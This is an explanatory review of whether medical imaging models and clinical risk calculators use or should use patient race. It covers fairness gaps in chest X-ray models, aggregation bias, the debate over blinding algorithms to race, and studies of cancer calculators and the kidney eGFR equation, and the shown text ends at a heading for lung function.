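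The correlation of 0.71 is large, and encoding race probably has something to do with the differences in error between groups. But the evidence is weaker than the total of 3,456 models might lead readers to think, because each correlation can include at most 36 ordinary models, and the reported p-value for effusion and race implies about 30. These models differed in how fast they learned and how strongly the software discouraged large weights. Such settings could affect both how much information of any kind an encoder captures and how its errors differ across groups, without one causing the other. Yang and colleagues also note that a model can encode demographic information without using it.

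They also built test sets balanced for age, race and disease. This reduced some gaps, including the race gap for "no finding", but significant gaps remained.

### What retraining achieved

Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the gaps by changing how the models were trained. Some methods gave more weight to underrepresented groups or to the group on which the model did worst. Others penalized the encoder for features that reveal a patient's group. In Boston, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had an underdiagnosis gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults, and several of these methods closed it with little loss of AUROC.

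For "no finding", however, models with more equal error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups (the correlation between the two gaps was −0.64 for race). A hospital that reads the scores as probabilities could therefore misjudge one group's risk more than before. Fairer models for this label also had lower precision and F1 scores.

The gains often disappeared when the team tested the Boston models on patients from the other five datasets. A model with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high one elsewhere, but the same wasn't true of fairness. In 5 of 16 combinations of label and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the link was positive but weak.

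To explain this, Yang and colleagues break the gap at a new hospital into two parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate).

Retraining can reduce a model's gap at the hospital where it was trained, but it doesn't control the gap at other hospitals. For example, a "no finding" model trained at Stanford underdiagnosed men and women almost equally there. In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. The two hospitals differ in their patients, disease rates and images, so a model with similar error rates across groups at one may not have them at the other. Race is especially likely to cause this problem if it stands in for social conditions, since these differ from place to place.

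Choosing the Boston model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps on outside datasets, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Methods that remove demographic information from the features also did best. Both results suggest that models had used that information. But the averages cover 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, and only the Stanford dataset records race. At most eight of the combinations involve race, and four of those combine it with sex, so the result is mostly about age and sex.

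In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton quotes Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, advising hospitals to evaluate any outside model on their own patients. This advice is sensible whether or not the gaps come from race.

### Training data that ties race to a disease

A model is more likely to use race if race predicts the label in its training data. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, deliberately created this situation when they trained models to distinguish brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. In the biased training sets, most of the patients with Alzheimer's came from one group and most of the healthy people from the other. The test sets reversed the pattern, so a model that had learned to use the group would do badly.

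Performance fell sharply when the groups were men and women. It fell less when they were Black and White, but the researchers could not make the racial imbalance as severe, because the dataset included only 85 Black participants.

They also compared heat maps. If a biased model uses race, the brain regions that gain influence in it should be the ones that matter to a race classifier. The correlations between the two sets of regions ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 for sex, but for race they were 0.32 in one type of network and 0.08 in the other. Under a stricter test that accounted for how the team calculated these correlations, the 0.08 was significant and the 0.32 was not. These results are too inconsistent to establish a racial shortcut.

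Achara and colleagues conclude that imbalance by race can cause shortcut learning. That is plausible, though their evidence is much stronger for sex than for race. The experiment also can't show how often such learning happens in practice, because hospital data rarely tie race to a disease as tightly as these training sets did.

### Removing race from the features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how much diagnostic accuracy depends on race. They took frozen features for 230,697 Boston X-rays from six foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. For each patient attribute, including race, they subtracted the part of every feature that a linear formula could predict from that attribute. They then trained a new diagnostic layer on the remainder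 and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

They did this for 24 attributes and 10 findings.

| Attribute | AUROC for predicting it from the features | Average fall in diagnostic AUROC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The features encoded race more strongly than heart failure, but removing heart failure from them reduced accuracy 12 times as much as removing race did. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding explained about half of the variation in these losses, and how strongly the features encoded the attribute explained less than 1 percent more.

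Removing race also barely changed the race gap in AUROC, from 0.071 to 0.070. When the team removed heart failure and an irregular heartbeat along with race, the gap grew to 0.079. They got similar results for CheXzero, a model that learns from X-rays and their reports. Removing race lowered its AUROC by 0.0013, while the race gap was 0.059. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* had reported that such a model encodes more about race than radiologists can infer and has larger fairness gaps than they do.

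This is strong evidence that these models gain little accuracy from race, but weaker evidence that race doesn't affect their errors. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as something that changes fairness without improving accuracy much, and a test based on AUROC could miss such a shortcut. The model in the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.92 and a sensitivity of 80 percent in each group. If it used race to lower every score in Group B by 0.17 standard deviations, sensitivity in Group B would fall to 75 percent, and the model would miss five more of every 100 sick patients in that group. But if the groups were equal in size, the overall AUROC would change by less than 0.001.

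The race gap may also have persisted because much of it is noise, which removing race could not reduce. Kim and colleagues measured the difference between the best and worst results among four racial groups. Chance alone produces such a gap, about 0.046 in a similar comparison that Lotfinia and colleagues made at the same hospital. Averaged over findings, the four groups' AUROCs in the Kim study were all between 0.75 and 0.77.

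Finally, the subtraction removed only the information about race that a linear formula can detect. A small neural network could still predict race from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.91. A linear diagnostic layer can't use that remaining information, but a more complex one might.

### How large the effect is likely to be

The studies that found the clearest signs that models use race trained whole networks, while those of Kim and Lotfinia mostly kept public encoders frozen and fitted only a final layer. This may explain part of the disagreement. Training a whole network on hospital data can build a link between race and disease into the encoder, which cannot happen when the encoder is frozen. Hospitals' models often do adapt the encoder, so results from frozen encoders may understate the risk. But Glocker and Khara also trained whole networks and found little sign that race mattered.

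Models also seem to use some attributes more than others. Age has more influence than race in most of these experiments, probably because it is a better guide to disease. In the Kim study, removing age lowered AUROC by 0.012, eight times as much as removing race did. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) likewise found that removing sex, race and age together from frozen features narrowed the underdiagnosis gaps between age groups.

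The most plausible reading is that some diagnostic models use race, at least for some diseases, but that this is seldom the main cause of their unequal errors. The results of Brown and colleagues' intervention are hard to explain if race has no influence. But Lotfinia and colleagues found race gaps as large in an untrained encoder as in trained ones, which is evidence against the use of race being the main cause.

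No one has yet measured what share of an ordinary model's race gap comes from the model's use of race. Researchers could estimate it by repeating the intervention for many diseases at several hospitals and comparing error rates at a fixed threshold. They would also need diagnoses that doctors had confirmed independently of the radiologists' reports.

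## Why withholding race can create errors of its own

A model can also make errors because it has no information about race. If two groups have different risks at the same test result, a model that can't tell the groups apart has to give both the same risk estimate, and that estimate will be wrong for at least one of them.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lists aggregation bias as one of six sources of harm in machine learning. It arises when developers fit one model to groups that differ in p(Y|X), the probability of outcome Y given inputs X.

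Diabetes is one example. Doctors diagnose and monitor it with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Studies suggest that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women, and the complications of diabetes also differ by ethnicity. A single model that predicts complications is therefore unlikely to be the best one for any group, even if the training data represents every group equally.

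More data doesn't fix aggregation bias. If a model fails on women because its training data included too few of them, the developer can collect more images of women. With aggregation bias, data from more patients would only make the model's estimate of the wrong average more precise. Suresh and Guttag add that fairness through unawareness doesn't address the problem.

### Baseline risk and the meaning of a measurement

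Two groups can have different risks at the same test result because one group's risk was higher to begin with, or because the result means something different in each group. Bayes' rule separates the two:

odds of disease after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

In this hypothetical example, people from three groups take the same test and test positive. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often sick people get a positive result than healthy people do.

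| | Risk before the test | Sick people who test positive | Healthy people who test positive | Risk after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Group with a higher baseline risk | 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Group in which healthy people often test positive | 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |

The test has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in the first two groups, so an audit of error rates would find nothing wrong. Only a check of calibration within each group would show that a positive result means a 47 percent risk in one and a 67 percent risk in the other. In the third group, the measurement itself is misleading, and researchers suspect the same of HbA1c.

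A disease can be more common in one group without causing aggregation bias. If the inputs capture the reasons for the difference, patients with the same inputs have the same risk, and knowing their race doesn't improve the prediction. The earlier example of dense and faint shadows on X-rays was such a case.

### What the best race-neutral model predicts

Consider all the patients with the same inputs x, and suppose that a share q of them have the disease. If a model gives each of them the probability p, the average penalty in training is

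−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. Training therefore pushes the prediction toward the share of these patients who are ill. Group a makes up a fraction P(a|x) of them, and its members have a risk of rₐ(x). Adding up the groups gives

r(x) = Σₐ P(a|x) · rₐ(x).

The best race-neutral prediction for a patient is the average of the risks for each racial group among patients with the same inputs, weighted by the probability that such a patient belongs to each group. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to take race out of existing risk calculators. For lung cancer, it computes each person's risk four times, as if the person were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and takes the weighted average.

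Suppose 1,000 patients have the same reading on some test. Of these, 800 belong to Group A and have a 10 percent risk, so 80 of them are ill. The other 200 belong to Group B and have a 20 percent risk, so 40 of them are ill. If the inputs don't reveal the group, the best prediction for everyone is 120 in 1,000, or 12 percent. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 15 percent, they will treat nobody, even though everyone in Group B has a risk above that threshold.

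The 12 percent prediction is perfectly calibrated for the 1,000 patients taken together, but it can hurt the larger group too. If the treatment threshold were 11 percent, doctors would treat everyone, including 800 people whose risk is too low to justify treatment. Making the groups equal in size would change the prediction to 15 percent, which would still be wrong for both groups.

The net loss from not treating Group B is smaller than the benefit its 40 sick patients miss, because treatment also has costs. In the framework that Coots and Saghafian's team use, doctors set the threshold at the risk where the expected benefits of treatment equal its costs. At a threshold of 15 percent, the costs of treating 200 people therefore equal the benefit to 30 sick patients. Treating Group B would help 40, so the net loss from not treating it equals the benefit to 10. The loss can be much larger if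 a shortage sets the threshold, as with donor organs, because patients well above the break-even risk may then go untreated.

### When the inputs reveal race

Now suppose the model also has an image from which it can infer a 0.95 probability that a patient belongs to Group B. The best prediction becomes 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 19.5 percent, and the patient gets treatment. This is almost the same as a race-aware model's prediction, even though nobody gave the model the patient's race.

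How many patients benefit depends on how well the inputs separate the groups. The table applies the bell-curve model from earlier sections to this example, assuming the trained model makes ideal use of whatever information about race the inputs contain.

| AUROC for predicting race | Inputs with about this AUROC | Group B patients above the 15% threshold | Group A patients above it |
|---|---|---|---|
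| 0.50 | Inputs unrelated to race | 0% | 0% |
| 0.65 | Age, sex, disease and build | 1% | less than 1% |
| 0.79 | Features of a diagnostic X-ray model | 26% | 4% |
| 0.98 | A whole chest X-ray | 84% | 3% |

An AUROC of 0.65 is well above chance but nearly useless here. At 0.98, most of the higher-risk group gets treated. The row for diagnostic features shows that information in the pixels helps only if the encoder keeps it.

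*Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can infer a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, give the cost of withholding race exactly for one common penalty, the squared difference between prediction and outcome. They compare a model without race to an ideal model that has it. The extra error has three parts, which come from limited data, from a model too simple for the task, and from the missing information about race. With two groups, the last part for patients with inputs x is

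P(A|x) · P(B|x) · (r_B(x) − r_A(x))².

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0016 when the inputs contain no information about race, and about 0.0005 for the patient whose image suggests Group B. It is zero if the groups have the same risk at x, or if x identifies the patient's group. Withholding race therefore does the most harm when race helps predict the outcome and the model can't infer race from the inputs.

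The more the other inputs reveal about a patient's race, the less withholding race changes a model's predictions. If they reveal it fully, an ideal race-neutral model makes the same predictions as a race-aware one. Withholding race then causes no errors, but it also prevents none of the harms the developers feared from a model that uses race.

Withholding race probably does little harm when a model reads chest X-rays. The image often shows the disease itself, so patients with similar images should have similar risks whatever their race. Kim and colleagues' finding that diagnostic accuracy barely fell without race is consistent with this. Withholding race is more likely to cause errors in a calculator with a handful of inputs, because those inputs contain less information about both the disease and the patient's race.

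Liu and colleagues also tested their theory on census data from 48,842 people, using a simple model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out the group variable made the scores only slightly less calibrated. Models with fewer inputs were less well calibrated across groups, as the theory predicts. However, neither this dataset nor their other one, on criminal defendants, is medical or contains images.

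### Why a real model may fall short of the ideal

Even when its inputs reveal race, a model can fail to reach the weighted average because it is too simple. Suppose that each unit of a blood marker adds 2 percentage points of risk in Group A and 4 in Group B, starting from zero. At 5 units, the risks are 10 and 20 percent, as before. A formula that only adds up its inputs can use a proxy for race to raise every prediction in Group B by 10 points. Group B's predictions are then correct at 5 units, but too high at zero units (10 percent instead of zero) and too low at 10 units (30 percent instead of 40).

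A formula with a single race term has the same flaw. The term can correct for a difference in baseline risk, but if the marker relates to risk differently in each group, the formula needs a separate slope for each. Neural networks can learn such differences, given enough data. Suresh and Guttag also suggest models that share information between groups while fitting some parts separately for each.

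A model may also have too few minority patients to learn from. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 20 percent, the observed rate typically misses by about 4 percentage points, half the difference between 20 percent and the population average of 12 percent. Minority patients also contribute little to the total penalty, so getting their risk right reduces it only slightly. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on a model's calibration error for a group, given the model's overall extra error. That limit is about three times as high for a group that makes up 2 percent of patients as for one that makes up 20 percent. Adding race as an input doesn't solve this problem, because the model still has to estimate the group's risk from the same few patients.

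Even a model that reaches the ideal can have unequal error rates at a shared threshold, as in the example of dense and faint shadows.

If the labels are biased, withholding race can instead help the group whose disease doctors overlook. The r in the formula is the probability of the recorded label, which may differ from the probability of disease. Suppose the true risk in Group B is 20 percent, but doctors diagnose only a quarter of the cases, so the records show 5 percent. A race-aware model will predict 5 percent for Group B. A race-neutral model that can't infer race will predict 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percent, which is still too low but closer to the true risk. If an image reveals with a probability of 0.95 that the patient belongs to Group B, the prediction falls back to about 5 percent, which removes most of the benefit.

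Data from unrepresentative patients can cause similar problems. The heart-failure score that adds points for patients who aren't Black came from data in which fewer Black patients died in hospital. Coots and colleagues suggest in their review that Black patients who got into intensive care may have had unusually good access to doctors beforehand. If so, the race term could underestimate Black patients' risk at a hospital that mainly serves people with poor access to care.

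### What successful erasure would do

Successfully erasing race from the images would bring back the 12 percent prediction. If an altered image x′ carries no information about race, then P(a|x′) equals P(a), the group's share of all patients. The patient whose original image led to a prediction of 19.5 percent now gets a prediction of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 percent, and falls below the threshold again. This happens even if the erasure is perfect and leaves every sign of disease in place.

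In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, a later version of their framework, Suresh and Guttag (2021) write that methods that try to make predictions independent of group membership probably won't address aggregation bias. They do see promise in transforming the inputs so that the same value implies the same risk in every group. Replacing HbA1c with a direct measure of blood sugar might do this, for example, whether or not the new measure reveals race.

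If the labels are biased, erasure has the opposite effect. In the missed-diagnosis example, it would raise the prediction for Group B from 5 percent back to 9. Developers therefore need to know why the recorded risks differ before they can tell whether erasing race will help.

### The argument over blinding

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that "blinding" an algorithm to race is misguided and may do harm. In their view, a preference for fairness should change how people use predictions, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not the prediction function itself. They show, using college admissions as an example, that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency.

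This may seem odd, since a decision maker who wants to help a disadvantaged group could just lower its threshold. That works if the blinded model ranks the group's members correctly. It fails if the model's inputs mean different things in different groups. Suppose that a hospital wants to reserve places in a care program for Group B, which makes up 20 percent of patients with each of these patterns:

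| | True risk in Group A | True risk in Group B | Race-neutral prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High marker, few symptoms | 30% | 15% | 27% |
| Low marker, many symptoms | 15% | 30% | 18% |

Within Group B, the race-neutral model ranks patients with a 15 percent risk above those with a 30 percent risk. Whatever threshold the hospital sets for Group B, the lower-risk patients will get places before the higher-risk ones. A predictor that uses race would rank these patients correctly, and the hospital could still decide how many places to reserve.

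*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), by the same economists, describes the limits of this result. The result assumes that the model predicts the right outcome, but models often don't. The paper cites software that predicted medical costs instead of health. The result also assumes that whoever controls the algorithm wants an equitable outcome, which may not be true of the companies a regulator oversees. In the paper's model, regulators should let companies use any predictive characteristic if the companies must fully disclose their training data and procedures.

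Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, make a similar case for medicine. They imagine a doctor who chooses the treatment with the best expected health for each patient. Ignoring any input that predicts illness can only lower that expectation, so leaving out race generally makes patients of all races worse off, whether race stands for ancestry, poverty or anything else. The argument is sound if the predicted risks are accurate, but the biased labels above show what can happen when they aren't.

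Critics reply that group averages can be wrong for individuals. Manski and colleagues quote one critic, Briggs, who calls race a proxy for many other variables, more often social than biological. The objection applies here because the 20 percent risk in Group B is itself an average. Suppose that half of Group B breathes polluted air and has a 30 percent risk, while the other half has a 10 percent risk, like Group A. With the 15 percent threshold, a race-aware model leads doctors to treat all 200 members of Group B, including 100 whose risk is below the threshold. A model that includes pollution exposure leads them to treat only the 100 who breathe polluted air.

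By the earlier accounting, treating nobody gains nothing, treating all of Group B gains as much as treating 10 sick patients, and treating only the exposed half gains as much as treating 15. In this example, race is better than no information but a poor substitute for data on the exposure itself. If some members of Group A breathe the same air, the race-aware model could miss them too, because their group's average risk is low.

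A race term can also hide the cause of a difference between groups. Vyas and colleagues objected to race in medical formulas for this reason. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, recommend considering social and environmental factors instead of using race as a stand-in for biology. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* concludes that race may be better used to check a model for unfairness than to make its predictions.

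The two sides partly agree. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, Manski acknowledges that racial categories miss nuances, and he and Mullahy say race is needed only until doctors can measure things like exposure to pollution. Two critics, Jones and Cerdeña, object that using race in the meantime lends legitimacy to the concept of race. The formula can't settle that dispute because it counts only patients' health. Critics who want to drop race before better measurements exist should accept that some patients may get worse predictions. Defenders of race terms should explain who will collect those measurements once a calculator works tolerably well without them.

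## What happened when clinical risk models dropped race

Researchers have mostly tested dropping race from risk calculators that use tabular records, such as age, test results and medical history. Race is much harder to infer from a dozen such inputs than from an X-ray, so withholding it should affect these calculators more than image models, and the results don't apply directly to image models. Adibi and Sadatsafavi observe that it isn't even clear whether an image model is race-aware.

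Three studies of cancer calculators found that dropping race made risk estimates less accurate for Black patients. But dropping it from the standard kidney equation made some Black patients eligible for a transplant sooner. For many other patients, dropping race changes no decision.

### Colorectal cancer that returns after surgery

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. Doctors want to know which cancers are likely to return so they can check those patients more closely. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5 percent of White patients, 12.5 percent of Asian patients, 13.0 percent of Hispanic patients and 13.8 percent of Black patients.

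The team fitted four models using the same clinical facts, such as tumor stage. The first left race out. The second, which the team calls race-sensitive, added race and let its effect vary with tumor stage. The third was more flexible and let the effect of every input vary with race. The fourth approach fitted a separate model for each racial group. The team tested each model on patients whose data hadn't been used to fit it.

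Across all patients, the race-neutral model was almost perfectly calibrated. Among Black patients, its calibration slope was 1.51 (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93), where 1 is ideal. Their real risks were about one and a half times as spread out as the predictions, so the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. With race included, the slope for Black patients was 1.09.

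The team then compared errors at a threshold of 5 percent. They set it this low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
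| False positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

The race-neutral model missed almost four times as large a share of recurrences in Hispanic patients as in White patients. But adding race didn't reduce the total number of missed recurrences, which was about 34 with either model, based on these rates. The model that included race missed about 10 more recurrences in White patients and about 10 fewer in everyone else. These numbers are small, and the improvement among Black patients, from 8.3 to 7.0 percent, amounts to one person.

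False-positive rates varied less across groups in the race-neutral model, with a gap of 5.6 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates, compared with 17.8 when race was included. Adding race raised the predicted risk for the three minority groups, so the model detected more of their recurrences but also flagged more of these patients for unnecessary tests.

Net benefit combines the two kinds of error. With a 5 percent threshold, doctors are in effect willing to accept 19 false alarms to catch one recurrence. As a share of the best possible score, net benefit is then

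sensitivity − false positive rate × (1 − π)/π × 5/95,

where π is the share of the group whose cancer returned. For Black patients, adding race raised sensitivity by 1.3 points, but the extra false alarms cost 2.9 points. Net benefit therefore fell from 72.5 to 70.9 percent. It also fell for White patients, from 62.7 to 60.4, while it rose by a point or two for Hispanic and Asian patients. In theory, a model can't do worse with more information, so the loss must come from chance or from a poor fit near the threshold.

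For Hispanic patients, close follow-up for everyone had a higher net benefit (67.5 percent) than any of the four models, so the best policy for that group may have been to use no model.

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. The calibration result supports this well, but some of the other evidence is weaker than it sounds. The gaps between groups in AUROC and in the share of positive predictions that were correct narrowed mainly because both measures fell for Black patients, which makes the model more equal without helping anyone. The AUROC for Black patients, which had been the highest of any group, fell from 0.79 to 0.76.

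The two most flexible approaches did no better overall. When every input's effect could vary with race, the calibration slope for Asian patients was 0.58, meaning the predictions were far too extreme. There were only 490 Asian patients, too few to estimate that many effects reliably.

### Family history that means less for some patients

A calculator might also need race because hospitals and surveys may record an input less reliably for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* by predicting who would develop colorectal cancer within 10 years. They used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69 percent of them Black. Most had joined the study through community health centers.

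A family history of the disease normally indicates a higher risk. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report one (5.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2 percent compared with 4.4 percent), although they developed the cancer slightly more often. White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer as those who didn't, but the ratio was 0.98 for Black participants, so a reported family history did not help predict their risk.

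A model without race had to use one ratio for the effect of family history in all participants, which it estimated at 1.26. The race-aware model estimated separate ratios of 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants, so the single ratio was too low for the first group and too high for the second. The race-aware model also estimated that, among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

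Adding race barely improved the model's ranking of patients, raising the overall AUROC from 0.606 to 0.613. But the race-neutral model had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and adding race improved calibration for both groups. Black participants made up 66.1 percent of the half of the sample rated higher-risk by the race-neutral model and 74.4 percent of the half rated higher-risk by the model with race, so a screening program that used the race-neutral model would have reached fewer Black participants.

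Zink and colleagues argue that unrecorded family histories are an important reason for these results, but simple arithmetic suggests they explain only a little. If Black participants had a family history as often as White participants did, about 2.7 percent of the Black participants recorded without one would actually have one. Their extra risk would raise that group's average risk by only about 2 percent, and the ratio for Black participants would fall from 1.74 to about 1.71, still far above 0.98. Even if the survey had missed half of all Black participants' family histories, the ratio would be about 1.66.

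Most of the difference must have another explanation. Some participants may have reported the wrong kind of cancer in a relative, or family history may predict risk less well in this group for reasons unrelated to records. Chance may also play a part, since the confidence interval for Black participants runs from 0.72 to 1.29. The team did find similar results after changing how they coded family history and after accounting for income, education and insurance. Whatever the cause, a model without race can't adjust for an input that predicts risk in one group but not in another.

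### Breast cancer screening

The largest of the three cancer studies shows the clearest harm from dropping race. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, used records of 931,186 American women who had regular mammograms. Their calculator estimates a woman's risk of advanced breast cancer, which is more often fatal, from her age, race, family history, past biopsies, body-mass index and breast density. The estimate helps her and her doctor decide whether to screen every year or every two years and whether to add other scans. The team refitted the calculator without race and compared the two versions.

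When the model included race, the ratio of predicted to observed cancers was 1.00 for every group. This is expected, because a model of this type with a term for each group will match each group's total almost automatically in the data used to fit it. Without race, among women screened every year, the model predicted only 61 percent as many advanced cancers as occurred in Black women and 28 percent more than occurred in Asian women.

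The calculator classifies the quarter of women with the highest predicted risk as "intermediate" or "high" risk. The table shows how many women fell into either category.

| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| All Black women | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| Black women who developed advanced cancer | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| All Asian women | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Asian women who developed advanced cancer | 6.1% | 16.7% |

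The calculator missed more than half of the Black women who went on to develop advanced cancer when it left out race, and a quarter of them when it included race. The version with race also missed 94 percent of the Asian women who developed advanced cancer. Kerlikowske and colleagues accept this tradeoff because the disease is much rarer in Asian women, so fewer women are harmed than helped.

AUROC would not have shown any of this, because the refitted model ranked Black women about as well as before while giving nearly all of them a lower score. AUROC was 0.682 with race and 0.677 without it, and among Black women it was slightly higher without race.

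The benefit to Black women comes with many more false alarms. Among 10,000 Black women, the observed rate implies about 50 advanced cancers in six years. The calculator that includes race would flag 5,850 of these women, including 38 of the 50. Without race, it would flag 2,410, including 24 of the 50. Adding race therefore flags 14 more women who will develop advanced cancer, along with more than 3,400 who won't. Flagging a woman doesn't by itself prevent cancer, and the study didn't measure how many of the 14 would benefit from more screening, or how much harm false alarms and unnecessary biopsies would do to the others.

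### How often race changes a decision

About 0.4 percent of the extra women flagged in that example would develop advanced cancer, which is close to the calculator's cutoff of 0.38 percent. When adding race to a model changes a decision, the patient is usually near the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment are almost equal.

Coots and colleagues measured the value of such changes in three calculators that include race. They compared each calculator's predictions with race-neutral ones, which they computed by averaging over racial groups as described in the previous section. One unit of benefit is the good done by treating or screening one person who has the disease or will develop it.

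| Disease | Decision and risk threshold | People who get the same decision either way | Benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | Statins, 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | Preventive drugs, 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | CT screening, 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The race-neutral predictions were badly calibrated. They underestimated the risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer for Black people and overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people. Even so, the benefit from adding race was small. For statins, it was equivalent to correctly treating two more people in every 10,000. By the same measure, no racial group gained more than 17 people per 10,000 for any of the diseases.

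This is a useful correction to studies that report only calibration, because a wrong prediction does no harm if it leads to the same decision as a correct one. But an average over the whole population can hide large changes in one group. In the breast screening study, dropping race moved about a third of Black women below the cutoff. Small gains per person can also add up, since two per 10,000 is 2,000 in a population of 10 million.

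Adding race to a risk model helps much more when a shortage sets the treatment threshold. If a shortage meant that only people with a risk above 12 percent could get statins, the race-aware model would raise the benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 without race.

Coots and colleagues assume that the race-aware predictions are correct, which favors those predictions. They acknowledge that adding race could make predictions worse if doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group. They also assume that treatment helps everyone equally. If one group benefits more from early detection, including race could bring more benefit than these figures suggest.

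### Kidney function

The best-known case for dropping race concerns an equation that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. Measuring this directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Earlier studies found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than others with the same kidney function, so a 2009 equation multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159.

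The race-adjusted equation multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney filtration rate by 1.159, which could delay a transplant. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients can start building up waiting time once their filtration rate falls below 20. Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the equation gives 18 for the one who isn't Black. That patient can join the list. The Black patient's estimate is 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so that patient has to wait until the disease gets worse.

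In 2021, a task force of kidney specialists and patients recommended an equation for estimating kidney function without race. The organization that runs the American transplant system required race-neutral estimates for new patients on the waiting list from July 2022. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes this as making Black patients eligible for referral at the same point in their disease as everyone else. A later rule let Black patients already on the list claim the waiting time they had lost because of the old equation. Patients need earlier laboratory results to make a claim, so those without them may get no time back.

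Earlier eligibility benefits people who need a kidney, because waiting time matters a great deal to them. But dropping race did not make the estimates more accurate overall. Kidney researchers tested several equations on 4,050 people whose filtration rate they had measured directly. The table gives the typical error, in the same units as the transplant threshold.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
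|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| The same equation with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Deleting the race term from the old creatinine equation for kidney function, as some hospitals did, produced the largest error for Black participants. Refitting the equation without race split the error between Black and non-Black participants, as the theory of aggregation bias predicts. The refitted equation underestimates Black participants' kidney function by about as much as the old one overestimated it, and the difference in error between the groups grew from 3.2 to 7.6.

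But the test provides little evidence about transplant candidates. Only 14 of the Black participants had a filtration rate below 30, so the equations could perform quite differently in patients near the transplant threshold of 20.

Adding cystatin C to the equation worked best. The level of this blood protein also indicates how well the kidneys filter, but it differs less than creatinine between racial groups with the same kidney function. With both creatinine and cystatin C, the race-neutral equation was almost exactly right for Black participants, and the difference between groups fell to 3.0, about the same as with the old creatinine equation that used race.

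A lower estimate of kidney function helps a patient who needs a transplant but can hurt one who needs chemotherapy, because doctors reduce or withhold some cancer drugs when the kidneys are weak. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues based on 340 Black patients in early drug trials. Across ten cancer drugs, removing the race term meant that 61 to 163 percent more patients would be ineligible or get an adjusted dose. The simulation used the 2009 equation with the race term deleted, so it probably overstates the effect of the refitted equation that laboratories now use.

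### Lung function

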